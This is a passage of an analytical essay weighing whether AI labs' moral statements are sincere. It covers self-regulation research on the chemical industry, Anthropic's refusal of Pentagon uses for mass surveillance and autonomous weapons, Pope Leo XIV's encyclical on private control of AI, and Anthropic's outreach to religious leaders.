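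Several critics have made this accusation. An expert at Trinity called a warning from Anthropic a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs as "ridiculous" (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics*). In the business press, Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is.

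Richard Seymour, writing from the left, argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented sums of money. He adds that this fantasy draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. He also observes that the warnings haven't hurt business. That is true of Anthropic's share sale, but the warnings may not have helped it either.

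In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) uses "criti-hype" to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. His examples are Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over fears that AI would wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead there who put the chance of AI killing everyone in roughly the next decade at 10%. Jones complains that journalists repeat such numbers without asking for evidence.

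Coxon is an odd example, since resigning from a company is a poor way to promote its product. Jones also says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic published data in June suggesting that its models already speed up AI development. The data support one of the steps in Hubinger's argument, though they aren't evidence that everyone will die. Jones is right that when an insider gives a round number, people should ask how the insider arrived at it.

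Timing is weak evidence too. Kahn notes that Amodei has warned for years about biological weapons, loss of control and mass job losses. A company that constantly issues warnings will issue some of them close to a share sale or a product launch, whatever its motives. A critic who attributes the timing to marketing would have to show that warnings become more frequent before such events.

### What chemical companies did

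Research on older industries can show how moral commitments relate to conduct when outsiders have good data. Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on members in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The American chemical industry was one. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

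The programme required companies to have certain procedures but let them set their own targets for reducing pollution and assess their own progress. The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They took emissions from a federal register, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were firms with well-known names.

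Members did not clean up faster than other firms, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. That difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant with its own record, a method that can detect an effect only from those that joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme made members worse. They also acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier at the start because they reported emissions more carefully.

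The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, members kept improving at about their old rate while non-members improved faster than before, possibly because the programme drew public attention to companies outside it. King and Lenox also described how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", since it makes good and bad companies look alike and lets a member cite the code after an accident.

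They contrasted this with the nuclear power industry, where an earlier study by Joseph Rees had judged self-regulation highly successful. Nuclear operators also assessed each other, but a government regulator backed the system. The industry body twice passed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes of its Responsible Care programme and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to a reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with helping to improve Responsible Care. He concludes that effective programmes need pressure from governments or campaigners and an impartial check on compliance. Even a programme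 that starts as public relations may become useful if outsiders can measure the results and embarrass its members.

### What companies say when campaigners attack

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied when companies make moral claims. They collected 221 boycotts that activists announced against publicly traded American companies between 1990 and 2005, and matched each target with a firm of similar size, reputation and past behaviour. They counted press releases about good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before and after each announcement.

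The average number of these press releases per boycotted firm rose from 2.42 to 3.37. Among matched firms it fell from 2.61 to about 2.4, so a general rise in corporate publicity doesn't explain the increase. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of such claims. None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott. They were no more likely than the earlier ones to involve a donation, and the donations were no larger.

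McDonnell and King's study is good evidence that companies use moral claims defensively. It is less direct evidence about labs that say they agree with their critics, because the boycotted companies changed the subject, whereas a lab that agrees repeats the criticism and makes it more credible. OpenAI responded to the backlash over its Pentagon deal in a third way, by amending the contract. McDonnell and King would call that a concession, and their count of press releases wouldn't capture it.

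Highly regarded firms that had already publicised many good works responded less, and the researchers think this may be because those firms felt protected. A lab with a long record of safety statements might say little after a scandal for the same reason, so either a burst of publicity or relative silence could be strategic.

### Testing the same ideas on AI labs

The 2025 scoring of companies against their White House commitments comes closest to addressing King and Lenox's question. Few companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations, but the scores don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. King and Lenox could estimate this because they had emissions data from hundreds of firms that never joined the program they studied.

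A study modeled on boycott research would count each lab's ethical statements before and after a scandal. With so few frontier labs, one odd case could decide the result. A scandal at one lab may also damage the others, leaving no unaffected lab for comparison. McDonnell and King worried about this too and mostly avoided matching firms within an industry, though they got similar results when they matched 50 of their targets that way.

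### Profitable and sincere at once

Even solid evidence that moral statements are profitable wouldn't show that the people making them are lying. Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, warned at length about weapons, job losses and AI escaping human control. Kahn called it as much a "marketing message" as a call to action. He noted that Amodei often cited Claude's "constitution", the document describing how Anthropic wants its model to behave, as a protection against these dangers. The constitution also distinguishes Claude from competing products, so what Amodei thinks the world needs happens to suit Anthropic's brand. But Kahn said explicitly that he wasn't accusing Amodei of insincerity.

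AI leaders' moral convictions may match their companies' commercial interests because customers and investors favor companies whose leaders hold those convictions. Suppose several founders each sincerely hold a different view of what responsible AI development requires. Those whose views appeal to customers and investors will grow their companies, while the others will struggle to raise money. The leaders of the large companies will then have profitable convictions, even if none of them chose their convictions for profit.

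When a company stands to profit from a moral statement, the statement is weaker evidence of sincerity, but it is not therefore evidence of bad faith. An observer should lower their estimate of the company's sincerity only if insincere companies make such statements more often than sincere ones do. Critics who infer insincerity from the benefit alone have not shown that this is the case.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that technology companies increasingly engage in ethics washing, but warned that the backlash had led people to a related mistake, treating moral philosophy itself as a communications strategy. She called this "ethics bashing" and argued that ethics is a way of evaluating competing policies, including a company's proposal to regulate itself. Someone who dismisses Amodei's essay as marketing still has to decide whether his proposals, such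 as taxing AI companies' outsize profits, are good.

### What would count against the strategic view

The strategic view can become impossible to disprove. Innes and Sam (2008) suggested that companies may cut pollution voluntarily to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, or to encourage tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. Both motives are plausible, but a critic who uses whichever one fits can call a company strategic whether it opposes or supports a law. The critic can test the view against a lab's actions only by naming the motive beforehand.

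| Suspected motive | What the company should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off a law | Promise more as a law becomes likely, and resist making the promises binding | It backs a law that enforces its own promises |
| Raising rivals' costs | Back rules that it already meets | It backs rules that would cost it more than its rivals |
| Winning customers | Work mainly on dangers that customers notice | It pays for safeguards that customers dislike |
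| Attracting staff | Take positions that recruits share | It holds a position that makes hiring harder |
| Doom marketing | Warn of dangers that imply power, and say little about ordinary faults | It publicises faults that make its product look weak |

Anthropic's record is mixed by these standards. Its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at hacking is what one would expect of doom marketing, but also of a company that was afraid of the model. Its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons sometimes blocked legitimate customers, which is hard to explain as a way of pleasing them. Amodei's support for mandatory testing is evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to put off all regulation, but it may still want rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Each company's lobbying records would be better evidence on both points than its leaders' essays.

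Amodei's suggestion of a tax aimed at AI companies' profits doesn't fit any of the five motives very well. The tax would take money from Anthropic, although rivals would pay it too and he risks little by suggesting it. He also says Anthropic's co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. The promise could improve the company's image now at no immediate cost to the founders, so it will be much better evidence if they keep it.

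## The view that companies should not decide these questions

Someone could be certain that Amodei is sincere and still think he shouldn't decide how armies and governments use AI. On this view, neither good motives nor technical skill gives a company authority over other people. US defence officials and Pope Leo XIV have both argued along these lines. The officials want suppliers to stop putting moral limits on uses the law allows, while Leo wants more limits, set in public, that would bind both companies and governments.

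### The argument from elected authority

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the officials' case to Amodei in person on February 24, 2026. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he said he wouldn't let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. Three days later, after Anthropic refused his demands, Hegseth accused it on X of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces, in a post reproduced in TechYes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff*.

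The department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for either, Breaking Defense reported, but he objected to a company setting the terms. He also said Anthropic's position could endanger critical operations and troops. These statements are hard to reconcile unless officials feared disputes over what the exclusions covered. They may well have, since at the February meeting Hegseth brought up a Pentagon claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir, a software company.

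The officials' argument is a strong one. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, and commanders answer to the president, while Amodei answers to a board and investors. There is also a problem when a system has several suppliers. If five companies provide the software for one military system and each forbids different uses, commanders can use the system only for what all five permit. Nobody would have voted for that policy, and possibly none of the five companies would have wanted it.

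But the argument depends on legislators having decided what is lawful. Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal* points out that Congress has failed to pass legislation governing the use of AI in national security. Older laws still apply, but where they don't cover a use or are unclear, "all lawful purposes" leaves much of the decision to the executive branch and its lawyers. Hegseth is unelected, although he serves an elected president. Elected officials also disagreed with each other. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Markey's office (2026) called the department's threats against Anthropic a "chilling abuse of government power".

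Parnell's assurance is also cheap talk, and it doesn't bind the next defence secretary.

### Why Leo objects to private control

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) writes that states once guided most innovation, but the main drivers are now private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. These companies control platforms, data and computing power, so they decide who gets access and on what terms. He argues that when a few companies hold this power, it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight.

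Leo uses two principles of Catholic social teaching to explain why this is wrong. One is the "universal destination of goods", which holds that God gave the earth's goods to everyone. People may own property, but ownership is subordinate to that purpose. He extends the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data, so a lab's legal ownership of its model doesn't settle who should benefit from it.

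The other principle, subsidiarity, requires higher authorities to support families, local communities and associations without taking over their decisions. People often invoke it against an overbearing state. Leo applies it to large technology companies, which he argues have replaced the state as the highest authority in the digital world and have practical power over everyday life. He therefore wants independent checks on them, transparent algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress.

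He therefore criticises alignment even if it succeeds in giving models good values, because AI companies will still have chosen those values. More moral AI, he writes, is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". His objection would apply to Claude's constitution even if every line of it were wise, because Anthropic decides what goes into it. Publishing the document lets outsiders criticise Anthropic's choices, but it doesn't let them change those choices.

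Leo still thinks it important to instil values and sound judgment in AI systems as far as possible. He appeals especially to developers because each design choice reflects a vision of humanity. In his view, they should be transparent about the values they build in and take responsibility for the communities they affect. He also says that people who design or fund products that exploit human weakness are morally responsible, and he wants companies and investors to check their supply chains for forced labour.

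He asks states for robust laws, independent oversight and a political system that "does not abdicate its responsibility". He wants governments to regulate who owns data and to use taxes and social protection to correct the imbalances that concentrated wealth creates. He also defends adopting AI more slowly at times, and says politics must be able to slow things down so that communities can still take part. In August he told Catholic legislators, in a speech published by the Vatican (2026), that their task was to guide innovation wisely without hindering it.

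### What "disarming" AI means

Leo XIV's best-known demand is that the world "disarm" AI. According to the St. Louis Review, he said in May that talks with industry leaders had convinced him of this, and that some "very troubling voices" among them had warned of autonomous weapons that humans could not effectively govern. In the encyclical, the word covers far more than weapons. Leo describes the race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets as a form of armed competition for commercial or geopolitical dominance. For him, disarming AI means giving up that way of thinking, freeing the technology from monopolies, opening it to public debate, and discrediting "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

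He says this doesn't mean rejecting the technology, but he considers regulation alone insufficient. He would therefore probably find Amodei's proposals inadequate. Mandatory testing would meet part of his demand for oversight, but a coalition of democracies that denies chips to its adversaries would still be competing for dominance, even if it won and behaved well afterwards.

Leo is more specific about literal weapons. He says it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, because moral judgment requires conscience and personal responsibility. He adds that armed forces must be able to reconstruct how they reached a decision, and that a human must keep effective control over lethal force. He also wants an international framework to restrain the arms race and protect civilians.

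Outsiders could more easily check whether a military system meets these demands than whether a lab serves the common good. For example, an investigator can ask whether a weapon keeps usable records and who authorised a strike. Leo's position on autonomous weapons overlaps with Anthropic's, but he would apply it to every supplier and every army, whatever their contracts allowed.

### Known principles, missing institutions

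On October 30, 2026, Leo XIV told AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican that the future of AI is not fixed (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He said people have a responsibility to guide and change its applications, and to refuse them when necessary. He warned that those who see only a race to win may forget the people left behind. A reliable system that serves people, he said, is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

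The labs' claim that competition leaves them little choice is hard to reconcile with this. Leo treats competition as something that people made and can change. A lab could accept that and still say, as Favaro and Clark do, that it can't change the race by itself. Leo called his answer to this problem perhaps the most urgent part of his speech.

The Pope said that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI and now need institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) gives his requirements as "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". These would let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps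 towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

If Leo is right that the principles are widely known, a lab adds little by announcing that it shares them. It would add more by helping to set up an outside body and agreeing in advance to obey it. Amodei's proposal for testing that could block a release is a step towards this, though it would create an American regulator and Leo mainly emphasizes international bodies.

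International bodies may be the hardest to build. Leo XIV acknowledges in the encyclical that the United Nations needs profound reform. He also fears that the treaty banning nuclear weapons will remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers haven't agreed to it. A ban on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way. Until such institutions exist, companies and national governments will keep making the decisions. Leo's long-term answer doesn't cover what each should do when they disagree.

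### The case for corporate conscience

On February 26, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said the company supported every lawful use of AI for national security apart from its two exceptions. This claim was narrower than Hegseth's charge of a veto suggests, because Anthropic said only that it would not supply its own product for those two purposes.

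Most people accept that an individual may refuse to help with something that is lawful but wrong. It is less obvious that a company may, since a company has no conscience and its executives are using other people's money, but the executives and engineers who would have to do the work do have consciences. Leo warns researchers, business owners and investors that if they look only at their own sector, they may believe their work is morally neutral while cooperating in violence. If they have a duty to consider whether they are doing this, it makes little sense to forbid them to act on what they conclude.

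Companies can also see new uses before legislators have considered them. Suppose an agency can lawfully buy location records from data brokers. Legislators may never have imagined a model that could combine millions of those records into a profile of every resident. A company that refuses to help keeps the question open until elected representatives can answer it. But if Congress debates the practice and expressly allows it, the company can no longer say that legislators haven't considered it and has to argue that the law is wrong.

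Sometimes the law will be wrong. Leo writes that no human power can legitimately deny basic rights, and he fears that rulers might do so with the apparent consent of frightened or manipulated people. He recalls that the Holy See at times regulated and legitimised slavery, and that his own Church didn't condemn it formally and universally until the nineteenth century. A supplier that did whatever the recognised authorities allowed would have helped with slavery for most of that history. The institutions Leo hopes to create could make similar mistakes, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

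But a right of conscience also protects companies whose moral views are wrong. A lab's owner might think laws against racial discrimination are immoral and forbid the government to use the lab's model to enforce them. Anyone who defends Anthropic's refusal because companies may follow their conscience has to defend this owner's refusal too. They could instead argue that Anthropic was right about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but then they have to defend those particular limits, and they can't do that by citing Anthropic's sincerity.

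### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to three questions.

| Question | Defence officials | Leo XIV | Defenders of corporate conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company refuse a lawful use? | No, if the military needs the product | Yes, and sometimes it must | Yes |
| May it set limits for others? | No | Not on its own authority | Yes, if buyers can go elsewhere |
| Who answers for the result? | The government and its commanders | Everyone from designer to user | Each party for its own part |

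The officials said that voters' representatives should command the army, but they also threatened to compel Anthropic to help under the Defense Production Act. A government's right to decide what its army does doesn't by itself give it a right to any particular company's help. Officials could reply that elected legislators had already provided for compulsion by passing the act. They would then have to show that the act covers a dispute over a supplier's moral limits.

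Whether a refusal restricts others depends largely on what else they can buy. In February, according to Axios, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work. "The problem for these guys is they are that good," a defence official told the outlet. A limit set by the only available supplier comes close to a veto, at least until the military can replace that supplier. After OpenAI signed its own deal, Anthropic's refusal could delay the Pentagon but could hardly control it. By this reasoning, a lab's claim to follow its own conscience weakens as its lead over its rivals grows.

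The government can also impose its refusals on others. If the Pentagon stops buying from Anthropic, it uses the same freedom as a company that declines to sell. But Hegseth also directed his order at the department's contractors and suppliers. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations), Duffy called Hegseth's statement so broad that it could only be a power play aimed at destroying the company.

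Leo XIV would make the people who design, train, authorise and use a military system accountable for their decisions. This strengthens the case for letting suppliers refuse, because it would be unfair to blame engineers for a use they had no power to prevent. But it also means that someone must answer for a refusal. If a company's limit stops a system from working and soldiers die, their families can vote against the president who chose the supplier but not the executive who wrote the limit.

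## Religious criticism and what the labs did about it

### The Rome Call

The Vatican began asking technology companies to endorse ethical principles for AI six years before Leo's encyclical. On February 28, 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short document that companies, governments and religious leaders can sign. Its six principles are that AI systems should be explainable, take everyone's needs into account, have people who answer for them, avoid bias, work reliably, and protect users' security and privacy. The Call also encourages new regulation for technologies that put human rights at greater risk, such as facial recognition.

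Microsoft and IBM signed the Call on the first day, along with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in January 2023, and Cisco in April 2024. None of these companies is among the five best-known frontier labs, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Pope Francis set up a foundation in 2021 to promote the Call. The text doesn't require reports, set penalties or give anyone the power to inspect a signatory's products, so each company judges its own compliance.

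IBM and Microsoft both restricted sales of facial recognition in June 2020, less than four months after signing this document, but they were probably responding more to the protests then under way over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and it announced this in a letter to Congress about racial justice. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it.

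### Anthropic at the Vatican

Vatican officials wanted a leading AI company to speak alongside Leo at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, and they chose Anthropic because it appeared to put ethics first. Hale (2026) recounts in *NYT*, a post in his newsletter about the Pope, that Cardinal Michael Czerny asked Amodei, who declined, and that Olah went instead. *Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope’s AI Encyclical Presentation* adds that the Vatican had been following the alignment debate closely, which made Olah a natural guest. A Vatican official acknowledged to the National Catholic Reporter that the invitation was unusual and said it showed how seriously Leo took engaging with the world.

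Olah was a devout evangelical until he became an atheist at 15, and he is now worth just under $8 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*

On September 29, The New York Times published a behind-the-scenes account by its religion correspondent, Elizabeth Dias, who had interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved in Anthropic's outreach. The article also appeared in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Almost everything publicly known about the private conversations at the Vatican comes from this one investigation, which other outlets have mostly repeated.

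Dias reported that Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical days before the launch. The document's firm rejection of machine consciousness left him "so alarmed" that he suggested Anthropic should withdraw, according to the Times, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. Some retellings exaggerated this. For example, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) said he was furious and had threatened to withdraw.

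Olah went ahead because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026). Two participants told the Times that after the delegation arrived, he and his team privately lobbied the Pope's advisers to take the prospect of conscious AI models seriously.

Leo didn't change his position. Paragraph 99 of the encyclical says that AI systems have no experiences, body or moral conscience, and that they "do not feel joy or pain". Hale objects that no lab or billionaire gets to edit an encyclical's doctrine. But the quoted reporting says only that Olah's team wanted the advisers to take a possibility seriously, not that anyone asked Leo to rewrite the paragraph.

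Anthropic declined to discuss the details of the conversations when the Times asked about them, ifeng reported. The company therefore neither confirmed nor denied the account of the lobbying.

### The same concern in public and in private

Olah raised his concern in public as well, which makes the reported lobbying look less bad. The nature of AI models was one of the three questions in his speech. He told the audience that his team had found structures in the models that mirror results from human neuroscience, as well as "evidence of introspection". He said he didn't know what the findings meant but thought they warranted "ongoing discernment". Gizmodo pointed out the disagreement between the speech and paragraph 99, which was clear to anyone who compared them.

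The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Olah described internal states that "functionally mirror" feelings, meaning roughly that they play a similar part in the model's behaviour. A model could have such states and feel nothing, so Olah could be right about how it works and Leo about what it experiences. They disagree about whether anyone knows enough to rule out experience.

Olah therefore does fairly well on the test of whether a company says the same thing in private, although people who met him privately seem to have heard a stronger version. Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar and former computer engineer, sat next to him at a dinner in April and came away thinking that Anthropic's leaders were relating to Claude "like a conscious being". This was Navon's impression, and Olah may not have put it that way himself. But if the impression was accurate, Olah was more cautious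 in public than in private. Someone who talked about consciousness only to sell a product would have more reason to drop the subject when no customers were listening.

Taking the idea seriously could also hurt Anthropic's business. If Claude had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for their own sake, the company would have to justify selling Claude's work. But a product that might be conscious also sounds more impressive than ordinary software. Gizmodo calls Anthropic's investments in AI welfare "part moral soul-searching, part marketing". That seems a reasonable reading, since the evidence fits both motives.

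Olah was less open about his disagreement with the encyclical itself. He praised Leo's work and cited the Pope's observation that AI models remain mysterious in important ways even to the people who train them, but he didn't mention paragraph 99 or say that he had considered staying away. Leaving out disagreements is normal politeness at a ceremony, and it is also a reason not to treat a ceremonial speech as a full statement of a company's views.

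Olah also said Anthropic had found that leaders across faith and cultural traditions share one conviction, that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". This assumes that the technology will arrive, whereas Leo argues that people can slow it down and refuse some of its uses. A religious leader who wanted the labs to stop could accept Olah's sentence and still disagree with Anthropic about the most important question, which is whether the labs should continue.

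Olah ended the speech by asking for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Lobbying the Pope's advisers could be consistent with this request, since people who take a critic seriously often argue back, and Olah has evidence about AI models that theologians don't. But his team made its case in private, so other scientists and theologians couldn't check its evidence or reply.

### Meetings with faith leaders

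The Vatican visit was part of a larger effort. Olah began contacting religious thinkers in the autumn of 2025, and over the following months Anthropic hosted dozens of them at private meetings. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, a company post from May 2026, says Anthropic had spoken to people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hoped the conversations might influence Claude's constitution, the values it trains into the model and the behaviour it tests for. It said it didn't want to align Claude with any single tradition.

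Several people who attended a meeting for Christians in March thought the staff were sincerely worried. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the company seemed to realise its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom". Greg Cootsona runs AI and Faith, which advises technology companies on ethics. He remembered staff saying that the questions had become too big for them. In an account published by AI and Faith, a participant describes a similar admission but warns against reading it as a request for theologians to guide Claude's training.

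Anthropic's staff didn't all agree about what Claude is. The group discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God", according to Business Report (2026). An anonymous participant told the outlet that some employees didn't want to rule out that they were creating something to which they owed a moral duty, while others found that idea unhelpful. According to Beliefnet (2026), the same participant said that some senior staff became visibly emotional about how AI had developed and where it might lead.

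Green also said that sentience was not central to those meetings. Dias, by contrast, says the whole series of discussions had two purposes: raising the possibility of AI consciousness and learning how to apply human moral wisdom to the models. Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic held many meetings and their subjects may have varied.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who leads an AI ethics initiative at the University of Notre Dame, attended a meeting between Anthropic and Christians from several denominations. She told the Associated Press that Anthropic first explained its models in plain language and then listened to the visitors' responses. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should learn to read with a chatbot. She found the discussion more rigorous than those she'd had with other technology companies (AP story carried by ABC News,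 *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026).

Other companies have also approached religious groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on May 8 that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently sent representatives to the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, hosted by a Geneva-based interfaith organisation. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, and ABC News describes Microsoft as vigorous in its religious outreach. Journalists have published much less about the other companies' meetings than about Anthropic's, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic lobbied harder than its rivals or attracted more attention.

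### What the companies want from religion

Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Religious traditions contradict each other, so an average may produce a position that nobody holds. Suppose half the people consulted believe a doctor must never help a patient die, and the other half believe the patient should decide. A model that compromised by approving of half the requests would be wrong by both standards.

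Weighting the traditions would also be difficult. If each counted in proportion to its followers, Judaism, with about 15 million, would receive roughly 0.2% of the total weight. If all counted equally, the company would have to decide what qualifies as a tradition and whether, for example, Catholics and Baptists count separately.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, questions whether companies can extract moral principles from religion. He told the Associated Press that people often think of religion as a rule book. That picture comes mainly from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and it can distort faiths whose followers don't see them primarily as systems of ethics. It also leaves out much of what religion involves, including ritual and relationships.

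Anthropic says it wants something different from a set of rules, and its meetings focused on what it calls moral formation, meaning how good character develops and holds up under pressure. This partly answers Keane, since many traditions have thought about how character forms as well as about rules. It doesn't answer Leo's complaint that a few people determine AI's morality, because Anthropic still chooses whom to consult and which advice to use.

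The companies' knowledge of religion also seems uneven. Hale says he has met people who work on religious outreach at the frontier labs, and that few of them know Catholicism well. He recalls a key contact for Catholics who didn't know what an encyclical was and kept calling the Pope "Leo XII". Hale doesn't name the man or his employer, so we can't check the story, and one ill-informed employee would be weak evidence about a whole programme.

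### Hospitality and confidentiality

Critics have objected to Anthropic's hospitality as well as to what it told its guests. At the April dinner, an Anthropic leader treated the visitors to an expensive multi-course meal. According to Hale, the company also gave participants a mug, a handwritten thank-you note and a bound copy of Claude's constitution. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained on X that the company had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements "all while wining & dining them to the max". Hale adds that many of the scholars are working class by Silicon Valley standards and could find the luxury intoxicating.

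Neither critic shows that the hospitality changed anyone's mind. A dinner also costs very little for a company of Anthropic's size, so hosting one gives almost no evidence of whether the company took its guests' advice seriously.

The nondisclosure agreements raise a stronger objection. Many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, which is common in the technology industry. But The Salt Lake Tribune also reports that the company demanded confidentiality about key aspects of many conversations. This conflicts with Olah's request for informed critics, since a scholar who learns something alarming at a meeting may be unable to say why in public. The agreements didn't entirely silence the participants, 20 of whom spoke to Dias.

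Dias found clearer evidence that the meetings changed the visitors than that they changed Anthropic. Many participants told her they had arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings or awareness. Some remained uneasy, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. They may have changed their minds because Anthropic showed them good evidence. The people willing to talk to a reporter may also not have been typical of the participants.

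Green told Beliefnet that some of the Christians at the March meeting initially wondered whether Anthropic was trying to develop political allies among religious leaders. They had reason to wonder, since the company was in the middle of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic did gain some sympathetic voices, whether or not it meant to. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America who has corresponded with Olah, argued in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026) that many people at the AI labs share the Church's vision of humanity. He may be right about their beliefs, but that isn't enough to predict what the labs will do when that vision conflicts with their business.

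### How the rest of the industry reacted

Technology leaders' reactions to the encyclical ranged from praise to scorn. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and a congressman from Silicon Valley endorsed it, according to McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*. Gates hasn't run Microsoft for many years and left its board in 2020, so his endorsement doesn't commit the company to anything.

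Patrick Gruhn, co-chief executive of the AI company Perpetuals, thought most of the industry had barely responded to the encyclical. He described its first reaction as "a tepid acknowledgement" followed by a routine promise to use AI ethically. In The Catholic Herald's *Tech leaders should take Pope Leo XIV’s AI encyclical seriously*, he argued that companies need to design harm out of their products, and that a blog post or a donation made out of guilt is no substitute. Gruhn is vice president of a Catholic foundation and an investor in the Herald, so he was more likely than most executives to welcome the encyclical.

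Others were hostile. Hale says that much of the industry "sneered" at the encyclical. The best-known example came before it was published, in November 2025, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme to a post by Leo urging AI developers to cultivate moral discernment. He later deleted the meme. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in a 2023 manifesto Andreessen had already described "tech ethics" as part of a campaign against technology and life.

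Praising the Pope carries little risk and commits the speaker to nothing, so observers learn little from it. An investor who ridicules him risks offending Catholics and is therefore probably saying what he thinks. But someone who openly opposes moral limits may behave no worse than a company that endorses them and changes nothing.

Some religious conservatives were disappointed for the opposite reason. A guest on a Lawfare podcast said people on the Catholic right had wanted Leo to call for a "Butlerian jihad", a term from the *Dune* novels for a mass revolt against thinking machines. Leo was moderate by that standard, which may have made it easier for technology leaders to endorse him.

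### Did religious criticism change anything?

The closest thing to a documented change at a lab is an experiment at Anthropic. Anthropic says that at one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A mentor, for example, can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

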